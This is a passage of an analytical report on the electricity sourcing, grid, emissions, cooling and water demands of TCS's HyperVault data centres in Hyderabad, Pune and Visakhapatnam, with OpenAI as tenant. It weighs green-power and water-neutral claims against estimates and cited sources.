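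Certificates are by far the cheapest way to make the claim. Covering the first phase would cost about Rs 40 crore ($4.2 million) a year, compared with Rs 800 crore ($84 million) for the electricity itself at an illustrative Rs 7 per kilowatt-hour. Certificates also do the least to add new plants, because the plant behind a certificate usually exists already and the certificate price of Rs 0.35 per kilowatt-hour is rarely enough to get another one built.

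A long contract with a plant that has not been built yet helps much more, because the developer can borrow against it, just as HyperVault can borrow against OpenAI's rent. Part-ownership helps even more, but it takes capital that HyperVault also needs for buildings. Neither arrangement will improve the hourly figures much unless it supplies power in the evening.

Indian rules also require large buyers that use open access or captive plants to get a rising share of their power from renewables, reaching about 43% by 2029-30. If HyperVault gets its power this way, the law will require much of the renewable power it uses.

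### What HyperVault has promised and signed

In February 2026 TCS described HyperVault as "powered by green energy". In September it used weaker wording, saying that the Hyderabad campus would "leverage green energy" and that HyperVault would have "an energy model that brings together green power and reliability" (TCS). A data centre could get a large share of its power from coal and still fit either September description. TCS did not name a supplier, a renewable share or a method of matching renewable supply to consumption in either announcement.

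In October 2025, Nanda said HyperVault would use a mix of renewable and grid power. He said that green power cost less than grid power even when supplied around the clock, and that HyperVault would earn a margin by reselling it to tenants. Kawaljeet Saluja of Kotak doubted the margin, because landlords in India generally pass the cost of power through to hyperscalers. He also asked whether the utility's delivery charges would cancel out the savings. Nanda replied that the mix would still be cheaper once it reached the site.

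He may be right about the cost, since power priced at Rs 4 to Rs 5 at the plant could still be cheaper than the industrial tariff of around Rs 7 after delivery charges. But India is phasing out a discount on interstate transmission charges for new solar and wind plants, and under the published schedule little or none of it will remain by mid-2028. Saluja's point about the margin is harder to rebut, because a tenant as large as OpenAI can find out what power costs and bargain for the savings. In any case, a margin of half a rupee per kilowatt-hour on the first phase would bring in only Rs 57 crore ($6 million) a year, compared with an estimated rent of at least $100 million.

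Tata Power is the obvious supplier, though it would have to bid for the contract. Its executives did not mention HyperVault on the July call. When an analyst asked whether the company would now focus on selling directly to businesses and data centres, chief executive Praveer Sinha talked mainly about bidding to supply the states. By October Tata Power was promoting a data centre pipeline of more than 2.8 gigawatts, with 29 "workstreams" across 18 operators, according to Rediff's *Tata Power Powers India's Data Centre Boom* (2026). It called these opportunities, which are at an earlier stage than contracts. It had also signed contracts for 628 megawatts of hybrid and firm renewable power (Tata Power), but no published source links them to HyperVault.

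Tata Power could supply the first phase fairly easily. Supplying the full gigawatt would be harder, because matching its yearly use would take about 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels, and Tata Power's total renewable capacity was 6.7 gigawatts in July 2026. The company expects to pass 9 gigawatts by March 2027.

Tata Power's most useful assets for HyperVault would be two pumped storage plants, which pump water uphill when power is plentiful and release it through turbines when power is scarce. The first, of about 1,000 megawatts, should start up in early 2029, and the second, of 1,800 megawatts, in 2031. One of the first plant's three units already has a buyer, and Sinha named Tata Steel and other steel and cement companies as candidates for the rest. HyperVault would have to compete for a share, and its first building could open a year before the first plant starts up.

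TPG may push harder for real clean-power contracts than TCS would on its own. Part of TPG's investment comes through TPG Rise Climate, and a climate fund that owns a large share of a coal-powered data centre would have to explain that to its own investors. Jim Coulter, who helps run TPG Rise Climate, promised to build "in a climate-positive manner" (TCS) but did not define the phrase.

### Connections and lines

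Nanda argued that grid connections are easier to get in India than in the West, where some developers build their own power plants because the utility can't serve them in time. HyperVault plans to connect each site to two substations, so it keeps running if one fails, and to add batteries and captive power. Nanda did not say what would power the captive plants, which in India can run on coal, gas or sunlight.

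TCS has not published a connection date or an agreed power supply for any of the three sites. A high-voltage substation and its lines often take about as long to build as a data centre, and longer if landowners object. HyperVault can therefore meet its 18-month schedule only if it applies for power early or picks land next to a substation with spare capacity. None of its secured sites is in the four metropolitan areas that hold about 90% of India's data centre capacity. KPMG lists better access to power among the reasons developers are moving to smaller cities.

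On 30 June 2026, Tata Power had about 500 megawatts of renewable capacity that was ready but could not start up because the transmission system was late. A new solar farm contracted to supply HyperVault could be delayed in the same way, in which case the data centre would open on ordinary grid power.

A developer normally pays for the line and substation that serve only its site, while everyone who uses the wider network pays for its expansion. Tata Power plans to invest nearly Rs 10,000 crore in transmission in Mumbai over five years "on a regulated basis", meaning the regulator lets it recover the cost, plus a return, through charges to users. Rediff puts the Mumbai grid upgrade at Rs 15,000 crore. *Unstarred Question No. 798* (2025), a government answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, listed 700 megawatts of upcoming data centres in Mumbai by 2027-28. Households there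 are therefore already helping to pay for a grid that data centres need.

A data centre that draws power day and night can benefit other users because it pays towards the lines in every hour, which spreads the fixed cost. But if Telangana strengthens its grid for a gigawatt and HyperVault stops after 100 megawatts, other customers will pay for lines that nobody needs. The state could ask for a deposit or a minimum payment to prevent that.

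How HyperVault buys its electricity could also affect Telangana's budget. The state gives farmers free power and many households their first 200 kilowatt-hours a month, and industrial customers help fund this by paying above cost. If HyperVault buys through a group captive plant, it will avoid the surcharge meant to replace that payment. The cheapest way to supply OpenAI with green power could therefore require the state to spend more on subsidies.

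### Evenings, coal and diesel

National electricity demand ran at 260 to 270 gigawatts in July 2026, and demand in the June quarter was about 8.5% higher than a year earlier, according to Sinha. He attributed the increase to a hot summer, late rains and growing industry. Supply is tightest after sunset, when solar output stops but air conditioners stay on. HyperVault would draw about as much power at 9 pm as at noon, so it would add to demand during those hours.

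State utilities have the same problem, and Sinha said they now want renewable power around the clock or on a fixed schedule instead of plain solar. They will compete with HyperVault for the same plants and storage.

All three states still rely on coal for evening power. Telangana has its own coal mines and recently added a 4-gigawatt coal plant, while one of Andhra Pradesh's largest coal plants is in Anakapalli district. Maharashtra buys some of the power from Tata Power's coal plant at Mundra, in Gujarat. Andhra Pradesh has the best mix of sun, wind and pumped storage of the three, which makes Anakapalli the easiest site to supply with clean power, unless other data centres nearby buy it first.

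Backup generators will burn diesel at any site. HyperVault plans for "Tier 3 plus", a reliability standard under which staff can service any single piece of equipment without switching off the computers. A full set of generators for 130 megawatts would burn about 35,000 litres an hour and emit about 95 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Running them for 30 hours a year, including tests, would emit about 2,800 tonnes, or 0.3% of the site's emissions from grid power. Diesel would therefore add little to the site's climate impact, but the smoke matters to people who live nearby, especially in a suburb like Bopkhel.

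### How much power planners expect data centres to need

India's power ministry projects that AI data centres could add about 26.3 gigawatts of demand by the year ending March 2032, according to Rediff. That is about a tenth of national demand in July. PL Research expects data centres of all kinds to draw only about 4.4 gigawatts by the year ending March 2030. The ministry's figure is about six times as large, a difference that two more years of growth cannot explain.

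The ministry's figure is probably based on what developers have announced or requested, since planners have to start work on transmission lines years before the load arrives. That approach counts some projects more than once. If HyperVault applied for power at all three sites, planners could count up to 2 gigawatts for a company that has one known tenant. PL Research uses a more cautious method, which multiplies 4.5 gigawatts of installed capacity by 70% utilisation and a PUE of 1.4.

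The lower forecast is the better guide to how much electricity India will use, though the states may be asked to build for the higher one. On PL Research's figures, HyperVault's full gigawatt at 70% utilisation would account for about a fifth of all Indian data centre demand in 2030, but it is unlikely to be complete by then.

### New renewables or longer use of coal

The argument that data centres help renewables is mainly financial. Developers need buyers who will sign for many years, and India has too few of them. Sinha said central agencies had auctioned many renewable power contracts that state governments had still not taken up. If HyperVault signed one of those contracts, a planned plant that is now stalled could get built. India can also build quickly, having added a record 25.1 gigawatts of clean capacity in the first half of 2025, enough to generate nearly 50 terawatt-hours a year,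 according to Carbon Brief's *India's power-sector CO2 falls for only second time in half a century*. The full HyperVault gigawatt would use less than a quarter of that output.

The same analysis also supports the opposite case, because those 50 terawatt-hours were nearly enough to cover the average growth in India's demand, leaving no surplus for data centres. If data centres add demand faster than they add clean supply, coal makes up the difference. India had 249 gigawatts of coal and other thermal capacity in March 2026, with 38.7 gigawatts under construction and about 24 more planned, according to Tata Power's annual report. Sinha expects Mundra to run continuously until 2038 and says its buyers are taking all its power.

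Under government plans, non-fossil sources should reach 63% of generating capacity in 2030 and 69% in 2035, but planners still want coal to keep the system stable, according to Climate Action Tracker (2026). Capacity shares overstate how much electricity renewables supply, because a megawatt of solar generates far less over a year than a megawatt of coal can. But coal demand has been weaker than expected. Coal India, the state-owned producer, mined 768 million tonnes in the year to March 2026, 2% less than the year before and 12% below its target, according to IEEFA's *PowerPulse* (2026). This spring's jump in electricity demand may have reversed that.

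HyperVault's first phase is too small to affect whether any coal plant opens or closes. Its effect on emissions depends on its electricity contract. A contract with a new power plant that includes storage could cut the hourly emissions figure by 80% or more. A full gigawatt in Hyderabad could change Telangana's plans, because the state would have to guarantee 1.3 gigawatts every evening and will keep coal plants ready unless someone pays for storage on that scale. Until HyperVault publishes a contract, the safest estimate of emissions from OpenAI's 100 megawatts is the grid-only figure of about 830,000 tonnes a year.

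## Cooling and water

Almost all the electricity that OpenAI's computers use will turn into heat, which HyperVault has to move outdoors. The first phase could use more than 2 billion litres of water a year or almost none, depending on the cooling method, which HyperVault does not appear to have disclosed.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

In direct-to-chip liquid cooling, the heat travels in four steps:

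1. A metal plate sits on each processor. Treated water, often mixed with glycol, runs through the plate and picks up heat.
2. Pumps carry the warm liquid to a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to the building's own water without mixing the two. The cooled liquid returns to the chips.
3. The building's water carries the heat towards the outside. If it needs to be colder before it comes back, a chiller cools it the way a refrigerator would.
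4. Outdoors, a cooling tower gets rid of the heat by evaporating water, or a dry cooler does it by blowing air over pipes, like a car radiator.

The same liquid keeps circulating past the chips, so that loop consumes almost no water. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) calculates that filling a chilled-water loop for 100 megawatts for the first time takes 0.47 to 1.5 million litres. A cooling tower serving the same computers can use that much in three to eight hours. Masanet also warns that "closed-loop" cooling can still consume water outdoors. In a closed-circuit cooling tower, for example, the coolant stays inside its pipes, but the tower sprays them with other water, which evaporates.

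Some of the processors' heat goes into the room air instead of the liquid coolant. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) therefore begins by splitting the heat between the two. Cooling a room takes colder water than cooling a chip, so HyperVault may need chillers for the room air even if it does not need them for the chips.

### Litres per kilowatt-hour

Water usage effectiveness, or WUE, is the water a site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a tower needs about 1.5 litres to remove one kilowatt-hour. Operators also drain some water to stop minerals from building up. If that adds a fifth, the WUE is 1.8:

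100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour ≈ 1.6 billion litres a year, or 4.3 million a day

Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modelled liquid-cooled data centres in 57 cities. With evaporative cooling, WUE ranged from 0.38 to 2.63, with a median of 1.21. This table applies their results to HyperVault, assuming that the capacity is IT load and always in use:

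| Outdoor cooling | Litres per kWh | 100 MW, litres a year | 100 MW, litres a day | 1 GW, litres a year | 1 GW, litres a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, lowest | 0.38 | 0.3 billion | 0.9 million | 3.3 billion | 9 million |
| Evaporative, median | 1.21 | 1.1 billion | 2.9 million | 10.6 billion | 29 million |
| Evaporative, worked example | 1.8 | 1.6 billion | 4.3 million | 15.8 billion | 43 million |
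| Evaporative, highest | 2.63 | 2.3 billion | 6.3 million | 23 billion | 63 million |
| Dry | About 0 | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

A data centre in Hyderabad would probably use more water than the median, because Zhang and colleagues found the highest water use in hot, dry places. In cooler climates, the air removes more of the heat without evaporation. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) gives a range of 1.8 to 3.0 for evaporative cooling, and its estimate for a small Indian AI cluster works out to 2.0.

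The best-known public estimate for the Hyderabad campus is lower, at 20 million litres a day. The Pioneer's *Hyderabad's 1-GW data centre raises concerns over power and water use* (2026) took an International Energy Agency figure of 2 million litres a day for 100 megawatts and multiplied it by ten. This implies a WUE of about 0.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is low for evaporative cooling in Hyderabad but far too high for dry cooling.

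### Dry cooling in hot weather

A dry cooler can only cool water to a few degrees above the outdoor temperature. Masanet's rule of thumb puts the gap at 5 °C, so chips that accept water at 45 °C can rely on dry coolers until the air reaches 40 °C. Hyderabad gets hotter than that on some April and May afternoons. Zhang and colleagues found that dry coolers could work almost all year without chillers in every climate zone if the chips accepted water at 49 °C. With evaporative systems, the chips only had to accept water at 33 °C.

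Nvidia's Vera Rubin system can be cooled with water at up to 45 °C, so a HyperVault hall full of those chips would seldom need chillers for them. But OpenAI may not want to use water that warm, because hotter processors leak more current and draw more power. In the Hong Kong simulation with evaporative cooling, total electricity use was lowest with water at 31 °C. OpenAI's choice of chips and coolant temperature could therefore determine whether HyperVault can do without evaporative cooling.

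Estimates of how much extra electricity dry cooling needs vary widely. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) puts it at 25% to 35%, which probably reflects conventional data centres that need much colder water. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, dry cooling had a slightly better PUE than evaporative cooling in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature, because it has no spray pumps to run. Their results are the better guide to a new AI building's yearly electricity use. On the hottest days, however, dry coolers need much more power than their yearly average, because fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed (*Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, 2026).

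HyperVault could compromise by adding water sprays to dry coolers and using them only in hot weather. If the sprays ran for eight hours on 40 days a year and used 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the first phase would need 64 million litres a year, 4% of the amount in the evaporative example. But it would need 1.6 million litres on each of those days, when the city's own demand is also high.

### Water used at power plants

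Coal plants evaporate water too. Masanet adds their use to the site's:

total water = IT electricity × WUE + IT electricity × PUE × water used per kilowatt-hour generated

Indian rules limit newer inland coal plants to about 3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. If coal supplies three quarters of the grid's power and the other sources use no water, the average is 2.25 litres. At a PUE of 1.3, power plants would use 2.6 billion litres a year to supply the first phase and 26 billion to supply the full gigawatt. If the data centre also used evaporative cooling, at 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, the first phase's total would be about 4.1 billion litres a year, most of it used at power plants far from the site.

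This estimate leaves out evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which is very hard to attribute. Masanet cites US figures from 4.3 to 84 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending on how much of the evaporation analysts attribute to the dam and to electricity.

Dry cooling saves water overall, even on the pessimistic assumption that it raises the site's electricity use by 30%. Power plants would then use about 0.8 billion litres more, half of the 1.6 billion saved on site. The net saving would be larger with solar or wind power, which need very little water.

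### What "water-neutral" could mean

In September TCS promised "water-neutral design principles" for the Hyderabad campus. HyperVault does not appear to have published a water usage effectiveness target, an outdoor cooling design or a water source for the campus. TCS says its data centres use direct-to-chip cooling, but that design works with either cooling towers or dry coolers.

HyperVault could be water-neutral least ambiguously by using almost no water, with dry coolers outdoors and recycled water for toilets and gardens. It could also evaporate treated sewage in cooling towers and count only fresh water in its balance. That would spare the drinking supply, but farmers downstream of Hyderabad irrigate with the city's wastewater, and the evaporated water would not reach them.

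HyperVault could instead use fresh water and offset it by restoring lakes or helping farmers irrigate more efficiently. In the evaporative example, it would have to save or return 15.8 billion litres a year to offset the full campus. Those savings would help Hyderabad only if they came from the same river basin and would not have happened anyway. Any of these versions could leave out the water used at power plants. "Design principles" is also a weaker promise than neutrality in operation, since a campus can be designed to meet its goals and still use more water than planned.

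Outsiders could check the claim if HyperVault published monthly meter readings for each water source, the volume it discharges, and the location and measured effect of any offsets. It would also need to say how it defines WUE, because the international standard has one version that counts all water entering the site and another that subtracts water leaving it for certain kinds of reuse.

### Disclosure in India and the European Union

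The EU requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their total and drinking water consumption to a European database every year. OpenAI's first phase is 200 times that threshold. *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the EU requirement with the unproven Indian claim. However, the public can see only national and EU totals in the database, and operators can withhold figures for single sites as business secrets.

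India has no equivalent yearly duty for data centres, but its environmental clearance system can reveal more about a single site. Large buildings need clearance under a 2006 notification, and in November 2025 Maharashtra's environmental authority cleared an expansion by the operator Nxtra (SEIAA Maharashtra's *Grant of EC under the provision of the EIA Notification 2006* (2025)). Developers then file public compliance reports every six months. Amanthin Info Parks' *Six Monthly Compliance Report* (2026), for example, gives a data centre's water requirement as 40,700 litres a day in the dry season and 8,700 in the wet season. These appear to be planned requirements rather than measured use.

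The clearance rules treat data centres much like office blocks. Digital Edge's *Monitoring Report* (2025) lists a data centre near Mumbai under "Building and Construction projects", a category normally exempt from public hearings. According to The Pioneer, the policy expert Donthi Narasimha Reddy and others have petitioned the national government to create a separate category, with mandatory hearings, for data centres and other sites that constantly give off heat.

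The Hyderabad campus will almost certainly need clearance. HyperVault's application should state how much water the campus would draw and from where, so it will probably provide the first good chance to check the water-neutral claim.

### What other Indian data centres are doing

In September 2026 a senior Indian official called fears about data centres and water "flawed" and based on outdated technology. The official said new sites recirculate their water, reducing daily demand to "near zero", according to Business Standard's *Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge* (2026).

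Microsoft's new Hyderabad cloud region supports that view. Microsoft says the region will use effectively no water for cooling, and the company also funds projects to replenish water elsewhere (Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s ‘Zero-Water’ Promise* (2026)). Developers can therefore plan a large data centre in HyperVault's chosen city without evaporative cooling.

But the operator CtrlS seems to expect to use a lot of water in Navi Mumbai. The city has proposed a plant to supply it with 30 million litres of recycled sewage a day, and CtrlS would pay for the plant and pipeline, according to Assainar's *NMMC Proposes 30 MLD Recycled Water Plant For CtrlS Data Centre*. At a WUE of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, that would cool almost 700 megawatts of computers.

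The proposed water price is Rs 22 per thousand litres. At that rate, 4.3 million litres a day would cost HyperVault about Rs 3.5 crore a year, while a 1% increase in the first phase's electricity use would cost about Rs 8 crore. Water is too cheap to give a developer a financial reason to choose dry cooling, so the pressure to do so has to come from regulators, tenants or public opinion.

### Hyderabad

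*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* reports that India has "high" water stress, scoring 3.05 out of 5 on the World Resources Institute's index, and that 43.4% of its sub-regions are in the "extremely high" category. The national score doesn't show whether a city can supply a particular campus. Hyderabad, for example, pumps much of its water from the Krishna and Godavari rivers, more than 100 kilometres away.

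The city was already short of water in autumn 2026. In mid-October the state asked residents to save water and planned to have an enforcement agency act against violators (Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Asks People To Save Water, Reduce Power Use* (2026)). On 28 October chief minister A. Revanth Reddy told officials to keep monitoring reservoir levels (The Pioneer's *Telangana CM directs officials to ensure uninterrupted drinking water supply in Hyderabad* (2026)) and ordered government offices to use treated sewage for non-drinking purposes (Deccan Chronicle's *CM Revanth Directs Mandatory Use Of Treated STP Water In Govt Offices* (2026)). The state took these steps just after the monsoon, when reservoirs are normally near their highest levels of the year.

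Treated sewage is the most likely source of water for HyperVault if it chooses evaporative cooling. In July, Hyderabad's water board invited companies to finance and build a pipeline from its Nagole treatment plant to Future City, where HyperVault's land is. The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad water board to supply recycled water to data centres* (2026) puts expected demand on that route at 290 million litres a day by 2035. At its full one-gigawatt capacity and a WUE of 1.8, HyperVault would use about 15% of that. The board can treat around 1,878 million litres of sewage a day across the city, so pipeline capacity may limit supply more than the amount of sewage. HyperVault would also have to treat the water further before using it in cooling towers.

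The board did not name HyperVault as a customer, and the state had not yet issued its policy on reusing wastewater. A local conservationist quoted by The Pioneer accepted that development would continue but wanted data centre companies to fund water conservation. TCS's promise to be water-neutral could cover such projects, but the company has not announced any.

### Pune and Visakhapatnam

In June 2026 Pune's regional development authority asked for 1.2 thousand million cubic feet (about 34 billion litres) of water from the Mulshi dam to give the Hinjawadi IT hub a permanent drinking supply (Bhatkhande, in *PMRDA Seeks 1.2 TMC Water From Mulshi Dam*). At the earlier estimate of 150 to 330 megawatts, a full evaporative site at Bopkhel would use 2.4 to 5.2 billion litres a year. Pune could probably supply that, but HyperVault would be asking for water in a region where an established business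 district still lacks a secure supply.

The reported protests in Visakhapatnam concern Google's project. After a backlash over water scarcity in October, people familiar with the plans said Google's partner AdaniConneX would cool its campuses with air and draw on industrial water connections, separate from household supplies. They said the three sites would together use less fresh water than an Olympic swimming pool holds, about 2.5 million litres, according to The New Indian Express's *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026). The article gives no period for that figure. If it is annual, the three campuses together would use less fresh water than the single data centre in Amanthin's compliance report.

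The official quoted by Business Standard said Visakhapatnam's data centres would use mostly industrial wastewater, treated sewage or desalinated seawater. But the official also said all of their industrial water would be river water allocated from the Godavari and Polavaram diversions. Both statements can be true only if "industrial water" excludes the recycled and desalinated supply. By the earlier estimate, HyperVault's land in Anakapalli could hold 330 to 760 megawatts of data centre capacity, which with evaporative cooling would need 14 to 33 million litres of water a day from one of these sources.
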